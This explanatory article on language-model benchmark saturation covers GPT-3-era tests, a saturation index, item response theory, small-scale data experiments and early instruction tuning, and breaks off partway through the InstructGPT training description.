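In the first sense, a test is saturated once a model scores higher than people. GLUE reached this point by early July 2019, a little over a year after its release. SuperGLUE reached it in early January 2021, less than two years after its release, when Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3, compared with 89.8 for people. Researchers had fine-tuned both record-setting systems on the tasks. GPT-3, without such training, had remained far below people. The SuperGLUE scores are averages over eight tasks, and DeBERTa still trailed people on some of them.

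Human baselines vary in quality, so beating one can mean little. Models now beat the human score on TriviaQA, for example, but the human score mostly reflects the quality of the documents the annotator had.

In the second sense, a test is saturated when the best score is close to the highest possible one. That maximum is the noise ceiling, which is often below 100%, and guessing often puts the minimum above zero. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, corrects for both when it combines benchmarks into an index of model capabilities:

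rescaled score = (score − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

In the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 43% of the problems in the first three tiers had errors, so Epoch AI treats 57% as the maximum score for those tiers. On HellaSwag, chance is 25% and the noise ceiling is roughly 95%, so a score of 90% becomes about 0.93 on a scale where chance is 0 and the ceiling is 1.

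In the third sense, a test is saturated when its scores no longer reliably distinguish the best models. Akhtar and colleagues prefer this sense because several models can all outscore people and still differ clearly. Their definition also requires the top scores to be near the ceiling. If the best models are indistinguishable at a lower level, they call the benchmark "stagnated", since a new kind of model may bring back clear differences in scores.

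### Scores from 2020 to 2026

The table below shows six years of scores on MMLU and ten tests from the GPT-3 suite. The 2022–2023 scores come from Google's report on PaLM, a base model with 540 billion parameters, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The latest scores are the best in five reports on base models: *Olmo 3* (2025), *K2-V2* (2025), the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Think Twice* (2026). Some of these reports also include scores for other developers' models.

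| Test | GPT-3, 2020 | 2022–2023 | 2025–2026 | Model behind the newest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.3 | 95.3 (GPT-4) | 90.1 | Trinity Large, 5 examples |
| WinoGrande | 77.7 | 87.5 (GPT-4) | 91.7 | Llama 3.1 70B, in *Olmo 3* |
| PIQA | 82.8 | 85.2 (PaLM) | 93.3 | Qwen 2.5 32B, in *Olmo 3*, options listed in the prompt |
| ARC Challenge | 51.5 | 96.3 (GPT-4) | 72.4 | Qwen 2.5 72B, in *K2-V2* |
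| OpenBookQA | 65.4 | 68.0 (PaLM) | 46.8 | Gemma 4 12B, in *Think Twice* |
| LAMBADA | 86.4 | 89.7 (PaLM) | 79.6 | Llama 3.1 70B, in *Olmo 3* |
| TriviaQA | 71.2 | 81.4 (PaLM) | 85.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 5 examples |
| Natural Questions | 29.9 | 39.6 (PaLM) | 55.1 | Marin 32B, in *Olmo 3*, probably F1 instead of exact match |
| DROP | 36.5 | 80.9 (GPT-4) | 88.7 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1 example |
| CoQA | 85.0 | 81.5 (PaLM) | 74.1 | Olmo 3 32B |
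| MMLU | 43.9 | 86.4 (GPT-4) | 90.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 5 examples |

In five of the eleven rows, the newest score is lower than the one from 2022 or 2023, and in three of those five it is also lower than GPT-3's. The scores are lower because the reports use different procedures and cover different kinds of model, not because models have got worse at these tasks.

The effect of answer format is clearest on CoQA. Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, scored 12.4 when it had to write its answers and 95.8 when the Olmo team turned the same dataset into multiple-choice questions. Gemma could evidently find the information in the passage, so the low score probably comes from the form of its answers, such as extra words that reduce F1. On LAMBADA, eleven of the twelve models in *Olmo 3* scored between 74.8 and 79.6. GPT-3 scored in the same range on plain passages and reached 86.4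 with a fill-in-the-blank format that the Olmo team apparently did not use. The OpenBookQA row compares models of at most 12 billion parameters with GPT-3, which had 100 examples and a scoring rule chosen to raise its score.

Copying scores from one report into another can therefore mislead. *Olmo 3* lists Llama 3.1 70B at 91.7 on WinoGrande, while *K2-V2* lists it at 79.8. *K2-V2* also lists Olmo 3 32B at 90.3, the same score as in *Olmo 3* and presumably copied from it. This puts Olmo 3 32B at least five points ahead of models twice its size in the *K2-V2* table. In *Olmo 3*, where all the models were tested the same way, it ranks sixth out of twelve, behind Llama 3.1 70B.

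Scores within a single report give better evidence of saturation. DeepSeek tested two of its 2026 base models, V4-Flash (284 billion parameters) and V4-Pro (1.6 trillion), with identical settings.

| Test | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 88.6 | 88.7 | 0.1 |
| WinoGrande | 79.5 | 81.5 | 2.0 |
| HellaSwag | 85.7 | 88.0 | 2.3 |
| TriviaQA | 82.8 | 85.6 | 2.8 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 30.1 | 55.2 | 25.1 |
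| FACTS Parametric | 33.9 | 62.6 | 28.7 |

The last two are newer tests of factual knowledge, and the larger model scores far higher on them than the smaller one. TriviaQA also tests factual knowledge, but most of its questions are now easy for both models, so their scores on it barely differ.

Which tests have saturated therefore depends on what "saturated" means. Models have matched or passed the human baselines on SuperGLUE, TriviaQA and HellaSwag, or come within a fraction of a point of them. GPT-4's 95.3 on HellaSwag in 2023 was also about as high as the test's faulty items allow. In these reports, models have not quite reached the human scores on DROP, WinoGrande and PIQA, but strong models already score close together on them. Scores on Natural Questions are still far below 100%.

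### Why Hugging Face replaced its leaderboard

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard relied heavily on tests from this period. According to *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2026), its first version used six tests: HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC, MMLU, TruthfulQA (whether a model repeats common falsehoods) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The paper describes HellaSwag as challenging for state-of-the-art models, but that had stopped being true years earlier.

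Hugging Face replaced all six tests on its leaderboard in June 2024. The company's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives three reasons. Models had reached the human baselines on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC. Some newer models showed signs of contamination, particularly on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, because developers had included those tests in data for instruction tuning. Some tests also had errors. MMLU had wrong answers, and the leaderboard's version of GSM8K cut off answers at a colon, which penalised models that wrote out more of their work. Only the first reason is saturation in the strict sense, and the two tests that the company singled out for contamination were not in the GPT-3 suite.

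The replacement tests were harder and included MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question instead of four, and GPQA, which has science questions that experts wrote to be difficult for people outside their field. The best model at launch, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, averaged only 43 points. Five of the leading models kept roughly their old positions, so the old tests could still rank models to some extent.

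Part of the fall in scores came from a new way of averaging. Like Epoch AI, Hugging Face now rescaled scores so that random guessing counts as zero. In its example, model A scores 0 on a test with written answers and 52 on a test with two options, while model B scores 10 and 40. A has the higher plain average, 26 to 25, but its 52 is hardly better than the 50 expected from guessing. After rescaling, A has 0 and 4, and B has 10 and 0 if a score below chance counts as zero. B then has the higher average, 5 to 2.

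The second leaderboard lasted less than a year. In March 2025, a Hugging Face employee who posts as burtenshaw announced that it was "completed, retired, dead". The post gives no direct reason. It recommends specialised leaderboards run by other groups, and describes sharing the work in this way as more sustainable than depending on one company. By then, the project had tested about 11,000 open models over two years, according to Fourrier, who leads evaluation at Hugging Face. One user objected in the comments that the leaderboard needed only new datasets every few months. That would have kept it useful for longer, but would also have meant retesting the important models each time.

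### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues studied saturation across 60 benchmarks. They first found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only ones that appeared in at least five reports and had clear rules and recent scores, then added some from the research literature and others to fill gaps, such as a shortage of multilingual tests. The final 60 include fifteen from the GPT-3 suite, among them HellaSwag, LAMBADA, DROP, TriviaQA, SuperGLUE and later editions of WMT. A team of 23 researchers recorded the properties of each benchmark and its five best scores.

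The index compares the score gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty of that gap. Let s₁ and s₅ be their scores, as proportions, and n the number of test items.

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, roughly the size of the gap that chance alone would produce. If the five models have nearly the same score, R is close to 0 and S is close to 1. If the gap is large compared with SE, S falls towards 0. An S of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation, and an S of at least 0.9 as very high.

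The worked example is MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The best model solved 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%, a difference of five problems.

- The two products are 0.992 × 0.008 = 0.0079 and 0.982 × 0.018 = 0.0177, which add up to 0.0256.
- The square root of 500 is 22.4, so SE = √(0.0256 / 22.4) = 0.034.
- R = 0.010 / 0.034 = 0.30.
- S = exp(−0.30²), or about 0.92, which is very high.

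Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 in the top category.

### How much depends on the square root?

The usual formula for the uncertainty of a test score divides by the number of items, n. The index divides by √n instead, so it counts the 500 problems of MATH-500 as about 22. Akhtar and colleagues chose √n because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. They argue that dividing by n would give the largest tests tiny standard errors and "artificially low" saturation. But a small standard error is the main benefit of a large test, so the low saturation may not be artificial.

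With all 500 problems, the standard error for MATH-500 shrinks to 0.0072. R rises to 1.40 and S falls to 0.14, which moves the test from "very high" to "low". Recalculating the paper's other worked examples in the same way gives these values:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | S with √n | S with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
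| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 0.0002 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | near 0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | near 0 |

Across all 60 benchmarks, the paper reports a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions of the index, so the order is largely the same, but only 11 benchmarks (18.3%) stay in the same category. Using the top three models instead of the top five leaves 48.3% in the same category. The index is therefore a reasonable way to judge whether one benchmark is more saturated than another, but the finding that nearly half are highly saturated depends much more on the team's choices.

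The change matters most for large tests such as HellaSwag. In *Olmo 3*, the best of the twelve models scored 88.4 on it and the fifth scored 86.3. If the team used all 10,042 items, S is 0.82 with the square root, which means HellaSwag is highly saturated for these models. Without the square root, S is practically zero, which means the test separates them very well.

Neither version is clearly right. Using the full n accounts only for chance in which questions are on the test. Differences in prompts and scoring can also change a model's score by several points, and adding questions does not remove them. Using the square root instead makes a crude allowance for such errors, but the paper does not base the size of that allowance on measurements of them. However, all the models answer the same questions and often fail on the same ones, which usually makes the gap between two models more certain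 than either formula assumes.

The category limits are also hard to interpret. A gap is conventionally considered statistically significant only if R is above 1.96, which corresponds to an S below about 0.02. MATH-500, with an S of 0.14, counts as having low saturation, although the gap between its first and fifth models (99.2% and 98.2%) is not significant. The test would need about 1,000 problems for that gap to be significant.

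The index also doesn't check the second half of the paper's definition, that scores must be near the ceiling. It uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so the best model always reaches it. LiveBench, a test whose makers regularly replace its questions, has the highest index in the table although its top scores are only about 79%. Under the paper's definitions, LiveBench has stagnated rather than saturated, and the count of 29 can include other tests like it.

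### What did and did not predict saturation

The paper identifies age as the strongest factor, but the raw figures show only a weak relationship. Of the benchmarks from the past two years, 42.9% are highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years. The average index rises from 0.51 to 0.60, but the trend is not statistically significant. Age does have a consistent effect in a regression that controls for the other properties, and other differences between benchmarks may hide this effect in the raw figures. Still, a regression with about ten properties and only 60 benchmarks can fit its own data well without the results applying to other benchmarks.

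Test size was the other consistent predictor, with larger tests less saturated. This follows partly from the formula, because for the same scores a larger n gives a smaller standard error and a lower S, even with the square root. The result is useful to test designers, but it does not show that large tests are harder for models to master.

Several common ideas about how to protect a benchmark found little support:

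- Hidden test sets made no clear difference. However, only 4 of the 60 benchmarks have them, so the comparison could easily miss a real benefit.
- Benchmarks with a fixed choice of answers saturated about as much as those with free answers. With 28 and 31 benchmarks of similar age, this comparison is more informative.
- English-only benchmarks were more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average.
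- Items built from templates did not differ significantly from freely written ones.
- Frequently cited benchmarks were more saturated, but not significantly so once the team allowed for age.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, and a few, such as the puzzle test ARC-AGI, had remained unsaturated for years. The paper's summary presents this as a finding, but the analysis qualifies it because the expert-written benchmarks are younger overall than the crowdsourced ones. Experts also tend to write harder questions, which may be the actual cause of the lower saturation.

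### Ability, optimisation, faulty items and leaks

Much of the rise in scores must come from models becoming better at the tasks. DROP scores rose from 36.5 to 88.7, and questions that require counting and subtraction are hard to answer correctly by guessing. Scores also rose on tests that played no part in a model's development. The Olmo team set four benchmarks aside until it had released Olmo 3. On BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 77.6, compared with 64.6 for its predecessor, OLMo 2. It improved on the other three by 3 to 14 points.

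Another explanation is repeated optimisation. Developers try many mixtures of training data and keep the ones that raise their benchmark scores, so models gradually become fitted to the tests even if no test item leaks. *Olmo 3* reports that the team built its main test suite to guide such decisions, and that the last stages of training included a large amount of material resembling test tasks in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Akhtar and colleagues regard repeated optimisation as a likely reason for the effect of age, but they say their data cannot establish the cause. Older tests have also had more time to leak, and they were easier to begin with.

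Scores on some old tests may also have stopped rising because few people are still trying to raise them. Developers now concentrate on other skills. Olmo 3 32B, for example, is far better than OLMo 2 at mathematics and programming, but it scores 2.7 points lower on HellaSwag, 2.4 lower on Natural Questions and 1.3 lower on LAMBADA.

Faulty items stop scores from rising further, and they may explain why some tests level off far below 100%. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the saturation index to different types of task. The saturated mathematics tests all had nearly perfect top scores, whereas Natural Questions and QuAC were highly saturated well below that. Majumdar suggests that the question alone does not determine the answer in such tests, and defines a "reliability ceiling" for every task:

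R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing the question, and I(X; Y) is the part of it that the question removes. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely answers, which is 10 bits, and the question narrows them down to two equally good ones. One bit remains, so R* is 0.9. But if the key lists only one of the two answers, the best exact-match score any solver can expect is 50%, so R* is not the highest possible test score.

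Natural Questions has this problem. Someone who knows that Della Reese played Tess still cannot know how much of the surrounding text the annotator marked. The prompt could include some of the missing information, such as the Wikipedia article or examples of what annotators tend to mark. The rest depends on the annotator's taste, which a larger model won't recover. Majumdar's comparison is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it, because models may also lack some of the facts.

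Leaked test items probably matter more for the final few points than for the large gains. The paper's data are little help in separating the effects of leaks from those of faults such as wrong answer keys, because the paper counts both as known problems. Benchmarks with known problems were more saturated than the rest, but they were also almost two years older on average, and researchers have had longer to find their problems.

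### When saturation is good news

Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral in itself. If a test is valid and covers a clearly defined skill, scores near the ceiling mean that models have mastered that skill. GPT-3's 100% on two-digit addition is an example from the suite. The task has clear limits, the answers are certain, and anyone can generate new problems to check that the model has not memorised the old ones. The test can't rank the models that pass it, but that doesn't matter to a user who only needs correct sums.

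High HellaSwag scores do not show that models have common sense, because models can solve many of the items from the endings alone. When a test has too few questions, models with similar scores may still differ in ways that a longer or harder test of the same skill would reveal.

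## What are these tests still used for?

Developers still run many tests from the GPT-3 suite on base models, and researchers use them to compare training data and model designs in small-scale experiments. Small models, and large ones early in training, still get many HellaSwag items wrong. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, explains why a test can be informative for one model and nearly useless for another.

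### Why an easy test suits a weak model

A common version of the theory describes each model by one number and each test item by two:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The amount of information that the item gives about the model's ability is

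I = a² × P × (1 − P)

Information is highest when P is 50%, because the outcome is then hardest to predict. A strong model with θ = 3 answers an item with a = 1 and difficulty −1 correctly 98.2% of the time, so the item carries only about 0.018 units of information. An item with the same a and difficulty 3 carries 0.25 units, about 14 times as much. For a weak model with θ = −1, these values are reversed, so the easy item is more informative.

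Suppose every item on a test has a difficulty of −1. Two models with abilities of 3 and 3.5 would score 98.2% and 98.9% on average, a gap that few tests are large enough to detect. Two models with abilities of −1 and −0.5 are equally far apart, but they would score 50% and 62%.

Halving an item's discrimination (a) cuts its maximum information to a quarter. Items with wrong answer keys often have low discrimination, because models that answer correctly lose the point.

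### Choosing items to suit the model

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, built a testing method on this theory. They took the published answers of 102 base models to the six tests of Hugging Face's first leaderboard and estimated a and b for every item. A new model then takes a test in the following way:

1. The software gives the model an item and estimates its ability from the answer.
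2. It selects the unused item that carries the most information at that ability.
3. It updates the estimate and repeats step 2 until it has used a set number of items.

The final score is the estimate of θ instead of the percentage of correct answers. The team tried this on six models with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters, using 61 to 94 checkpoints (copies saved during training) per model. The table compares this score with ordinary accuracy on randomly chosen items.

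| Items per test | Rank error: random | Rank error: Fluid | Variance: random | Variance: Fluid | Steady rise: random | Steady rise: Fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | **10.1** | 29.0 | **10.7** | 0.47 | **0.76** |
| 50 | 15.2 | **8.8** | 19.1 | **6.5** | 0.62 | **0.86** |
| 100 | 16.9 | **8.7** | 19.8 | **6.1** | 0.64 | **0.85** |
| 500 | 9.1 | **8.3** | 10.2 | **4.9** | 0.79 | **0.88** |

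Rank error, the team's measure of validity, is how far a model's rank on one test is from its rank on another test of the same ability, such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande for common sense. Variance measures how much the score jumps between checkpoints, relative to its total change. The last two columns measure saturation by how consistently the score rises during training, where 1 means it never falls.

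The method was better on all three measures, especially with few items. With 100 random items, scoring by θ alone reduced the rank error from 16.9 to 10.6 but the variance only from 19.8 to 17.8, so most of the fall in variance came from choosing the items. The method also selected an average of only 0.01 faulty MMLU questions per 100 items, compared with 0.75 in random selections.

A low rank error is only weak evidence of validity, since HellaSwag and WinoGrande may agree merely because both reflect general skill with English.

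During the last 30% of OLMo 2 7B's training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items no longer rose consistently, while its estimated ability on 500 selected items kept rising. The test still contained useful items, but the many easy ones obscured them. Selecting items cannot make a test useful for models much stronger than the 102 used to calibrate it, because all the items that none of those models solved get the same maximum difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the difficulty estimates regularly.

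### The CORE score

A simpler approach is to use the whole test, but only on models of a suitable size. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) sets up a competition in which participants submit training data rather than models. The organisers fix the model design and training procedure at five scales, from 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters, so that differences in scores come from the data.

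The project has 53 tests. Its CORE score averages the 22 that give a low-variance signal even for small models. Each test is first rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. Thirteen use datasets from the GPT-3 suite: both parts of ARC, BoolQ, COPA, CoQA, HellaSwag (counted twice, with and without examples), LAMBADA, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SQuAD (apparently the original version), the Winograd schemas and WinoGrande. The rest include quiz questions from the television show *Jeopardy!* and artificial puzzles.

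MMLU is not part of CORE. The project's usual software scores the answer letters, and all the project's models with about a billion parameters were at chance by this method. Scoring the full answers instead, as the EleutherAI harness once did, lifted some of them above chance. But it put Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B all between 43% and 44%, while their scores with the letters ranged from 56% to 62%. The scoring method therefore affects which model sizes a test is informative for.

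Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, uses CORE as the target for nanochat, a small open-source program for training language models. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026), he estimates that OpenAI's GPT-2, which has a CORE score of 0.2565, cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. In January 2026, nanochat took about three hours and $73 to train a model that beat this score, and its leaderboard lists a 2.76-hour run in February. CORE's 22 tests are far from saturated for models at this level. However, two models with the same CORE score can have different abilities, because a gain on one test can offset a loss on another.

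Karpathy tries many ideas on a 12-layer model that trains in about five minutes, and reports that many, but not all, also work on larger models. One optimiser setting had to be retuned at the larger size.

### Which tests remain in current reports

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its Olmo models with their training data, divides its tests by the size of the experiment. *Olmo 3* describes a suite of 43 tasks with an "easy" part for decisions based on small training runs, such as those for models under a billion parameters, and a "main" part for decisions about the final run.

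*OPEN-1B* (2026), a report on a fully documented training run, uses the test suite from the institute's earlier OLMo 2 report. Its scores for the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 show why older tests are still useful for models of this size. After its main training, the model scored 67.5 on HellaSwag, 67.8 on WinoGrande, 50.1 on TriviaQA and 25.1 on DROP, which left room for improvement on each. It scored near the floor on newer or harder tests, with 26.9 on MMLU, 11.1 on MMLU-Pro (where guessing scores about 10) and 3.3 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. It also scored only 26.1 on ARC Challenge, which is an older test.

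Of these tests, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC and PIQA are still used most often. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) uses all four, plus LAMBADA and BoolQ, to compare model designs. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) uses the four to compare ways of selecting training data. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) uses likelihood scoring to test base models on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC Challenge. DeepSeek still reports scores on TriviaQA and DROP. WMT translation, StoryCloze, QuAC, RACE and ANLI are in neither DataComp-LM's 53 tests nor OLMES, the Allen Institute's standard set of ten.

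A test can appear in a current table and still be of little use for telling the models in it apart. *Think Twice* compares 16 base models of up to 12 billion parameters under identical conditions. Half of them score between 69.2 and 71.2 on WinoGrande, where the margin of error for one score is about 2.5 points. On OpenBookQA, all 16 score between 40.4 and 46.8, and the margin is more than four points because the test has 500 items.

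### Do small experiments pick the right training data?

Training a large model on every candidate dataset would cost too much, so developers train small models on each one, compare their scores, and hope that the best dataset for small models is also the best for large ones. Li and colleagues checked this with ten methods of preparing data. The scores of 412-million-parameter models correlated at 0.84 with those of 6.9-billion-parameter models, and the scores of 1.4-billion-parameter models correlated with them at 0.96.

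In a larger study, *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters and with three random starting points each. For each of the 300 pairs of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave higher average accuracy on the ten OLMES tests at a small size also did so at the largest. Results from models with 150 million parameters, which need about 2% of the computing power of the largest, predicted the better dataset in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes did no better with the same computing power.

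ARC Easy gave reliable predictions from very small models, while HellaSwag required far more computing power. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used the same models to investigate why the tests differed. They define signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the mean score. Noise is the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the mean. Across the OLMES tests, the ratio of signal to noise correlated at 0.79 with the share of correct choices, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted that share well.

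They also tried replacing accuracy with bits per byte, the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. Accuracy changes only when the correct option overtakes or falls behind a wrong one, but bits per byte reflects every change in the correct answer's probability. The table gives the share of pairs for which results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the winner at 1 billion.

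| Test | Using accuracy or exact match | Using bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | **93.0%** | 93.0% |
| MMLU | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| ARC Challenge | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| HellaSwag | 74.3% | **95.3%** |
| PIQA | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| TriviaQA | 68.3% | 85.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 65.7% | 82.7% |
| SQuAD | 59.7% | 61.7% |
| DROP | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| WinoGrande | 49.7% | 75.0% |
| BoolQ | 47.7% | 62.3% |

With ordinary scoring, WinoGrande and BoolQ were no better than chance at this size, although both remain popular. TriviaQA had the highest signal-to-noise ratio of these tests under the same scoring but predicted only 68.3% of pairs correctly, so a high ratio does not guarantee accurate predictions.

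The second column somewhat overstates the benefit of bits per byte, because Heineman and colleagues' formula applies the same metric to the small and large models. A developer may instead want to know which large model will answer more questions correctly. Magnusson and colleagues tested this directly by using the probabilities of answers at small sizes to predict which large model would be more accurate on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. They were right more than 80% of the time, with 0.01% of the largest model's computing power.

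HellaSwag's falling signal-to-noise ratio also shows that the test becomes less useful as models grow. Among models trained with about as much computing power as the 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2, scores differed by up to 18% of the mean, and the ratio was 39.8. Among those comparable to the 32-billion-parameter version, scores differed by only 2.8% and the ratio was 8.2. The noise hardly changed, so the ratio fell because the scores were closer together. TriviaQA's ratio fell only from 28.2 to 27.2.

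Which dataset looks best can also depend on the test. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares models trained on three web collections. On ARC Easy, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages, scored 56.0, and the one trained on C4, a more general collection, scored 47.2. On HellaSwag, the C4 model scored 32.4 and the FineWeb-Edu model 31.8, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer who relied on ARC Easy alone might favour text that resembles school science over other material.

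DataDecide, *Signal and Noise* and Fluid Benchmarking share several authors, and the first two share models, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. DataDecide's largest models have only about a billion parameters, and its measure counts picking the slightly worse of two datasets as heavily as picking a much worse one.

Training settings also affect how well small models predict the results of large ones. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports rank correlations between small and large models below 0.75 at standard learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights), but above 0.92 when the small models used much lower rates. Some wrong predictions may therefore come from how researchers train the small models rather than from the tests. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues that small experiments alone can never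 establish that a result holds at a larger scale, so researchers have to check it there.

### Base models and finished assistants

A developer who could predict HellaSwag scores perfectly would learn only which base model will score higher on HellaSwag. Users normally get a model that has been trained further, and developers judge that model by other tests. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), for example, compares the finished model with its rivals on programming contests, expert science questions and software engineering tasks.

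The Olmo team has added a measure that calculates perplexity on the difficult-to-learn tokens in real conversations between users and chatbots. The conversations bring the test material closer to ordinary use, but a model can predict a conversation well without giving helpful answers.

Scores may not even carry over between two ways of using the same finished model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared scores on nine benchmarks, including ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and found that those obtained through the interface for programmers (API) did not reliably predict those in the chat product most people use.

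## How did instruction tuning change the scores?

Instruction tuning raised some benchmark scores and lowered others, depending on the training data, the test and the prompt. The first large experiments, in 2021, trained models on public datasets much like the tests. OpenAI's InstructGPT learned mainly from customers' requests, most of which looked nothing like test questions.

### FLAN and T0

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters, and named the result FLAN. They took 62 public datasets and wrote ten instruction templates for each, such as a question about whether a film review is positive or negative. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking for a review.

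A model trained on one natural language inference dataset has an advantage on another. The team therefore sorted the datasets into 12 groups by type of task and, for each group it tested, trained a separate model without any of that group's datasets. For the natural language inference tests, FLAN also trained without paraphrase datasets, because the two tasks are similar.

The table gives zero-shot scores, with FLAN's averaged over the templates.

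| Test | LaMDA-PT (base) | FLAN | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 41.8 | **77.4** | 57.6 |
| TriviaQA | 21.9 | **66.5** | 64.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 7.2 | **35.5** | 21.2 |
| StoryCloze | 79.5 | **92.2** | 83.2 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 39.3 | **47.0** | 34.5 |
| RTE | 73.3 | **78.3** | 63.5 |
| WinoGrande | 68.3 | 67.3 | **70.2** |

Using the template that scored best on development items, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10.

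Some of these gains come from learning what form the answer should take. With five solved examples in the prompt, the untuned LaMDA-PT reached 34.7 BLEU from French to English, almost the same as FLAN without examples. On the first round of ANLI, five examples did not improve LaMDA-PT's score (39.0, against 39.6 without them), while FLAN scored 47.7, so tuning must have taught FLAN more than the answer's form. The OpenBookQA gain may also come from the prompts, since FLAN's listed the answer options and LaMDA-PT's, taken from GPT-3, did not. A change of this kind moved Mixtral's ARC score by 25 points.

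Instruction tuning helped little on tests that look like ordinary text. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronouns, many of which ask the model to finish a sentence. On ReCoRD, which asks for a missing name in a sentence about a news article, FLAN averaged 67.8, while LaMDA-PT scored 87.6 with one example. Wei and colleagues conclude that instructions are largely redundant when the task is the same as in pretraining.

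Including instructions in the training data raised the average score. FLAN averaged 55.2 on four held-out groups, compared with 37.3 for a version trained on the same inputs and outputs without instructions.

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) introduced a similar model, T0, in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. It has 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3. They started from a version of T5, Google's earlier text model, and collected prompts from 36 contributors. They held out four types of task from training: inference, pronoun reference, sentence completion and word meaning. The main version of T0 was also not trained on any of the datasets in the GPT-3 paper. T0 matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, all except HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

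T0's HellaSwag score depended heavily on the prompt. Its median was 33.7% with instructions and 57.9% without them. GPT-3 was also sensitive to wording. When Sanh and colleagues ran it on RTE with ten prompts, the prompt from the GPT-3 paper gave 58.8%, below the published 63.5%, and the other nine had a median of 53.0%, close to guessing. T0's scores are medians over many prompts, while GPT-3's come from one prompt each, probably the best that its team found, so the comparison if anything favours GPT-3.

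The two projects got different results with small models. Tuning lowered the scores of Google's models with 8 billion parameters or fewer on held-out tasks, possibly because learning about 40 training tasks used up their capacity. T0's method, however, improved even a model with 3 billion parameters. Sanh and colleagues suggest that T5's different pretraining and their own more varied prompts may explain the difference, but they did not test either explanation.

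Both models had been trained on dozens of academic datasets and could learn the conventions of such tests, including short answers and a fixed set of options. Holding out tasks cannot remove this advantage over GPT-3.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues drew most of their training prompts from requests that customers had typed into an early InstructGPT model. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements. The training had three steps:

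1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained GPT-3 on the contractors' own responses to about 13,000 prompts, some of which they had made up themselves.
2. The reward model, with 6 billion parameters, learned from the contractors' rankings of four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts.
3. Reinforcement learning used about 31,000 further prompts and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

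The reward model gives each response y to a prompt x a number r(x, y). For each pair in a ranking, its training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(x, better response) − r(x, worse response)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The value of σ is the predicted probability that a person prefers the better response. It is 50% when the two responses have equal rewards and about 88% when the better response's reward is higher by 2.

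In the third step, training maximises

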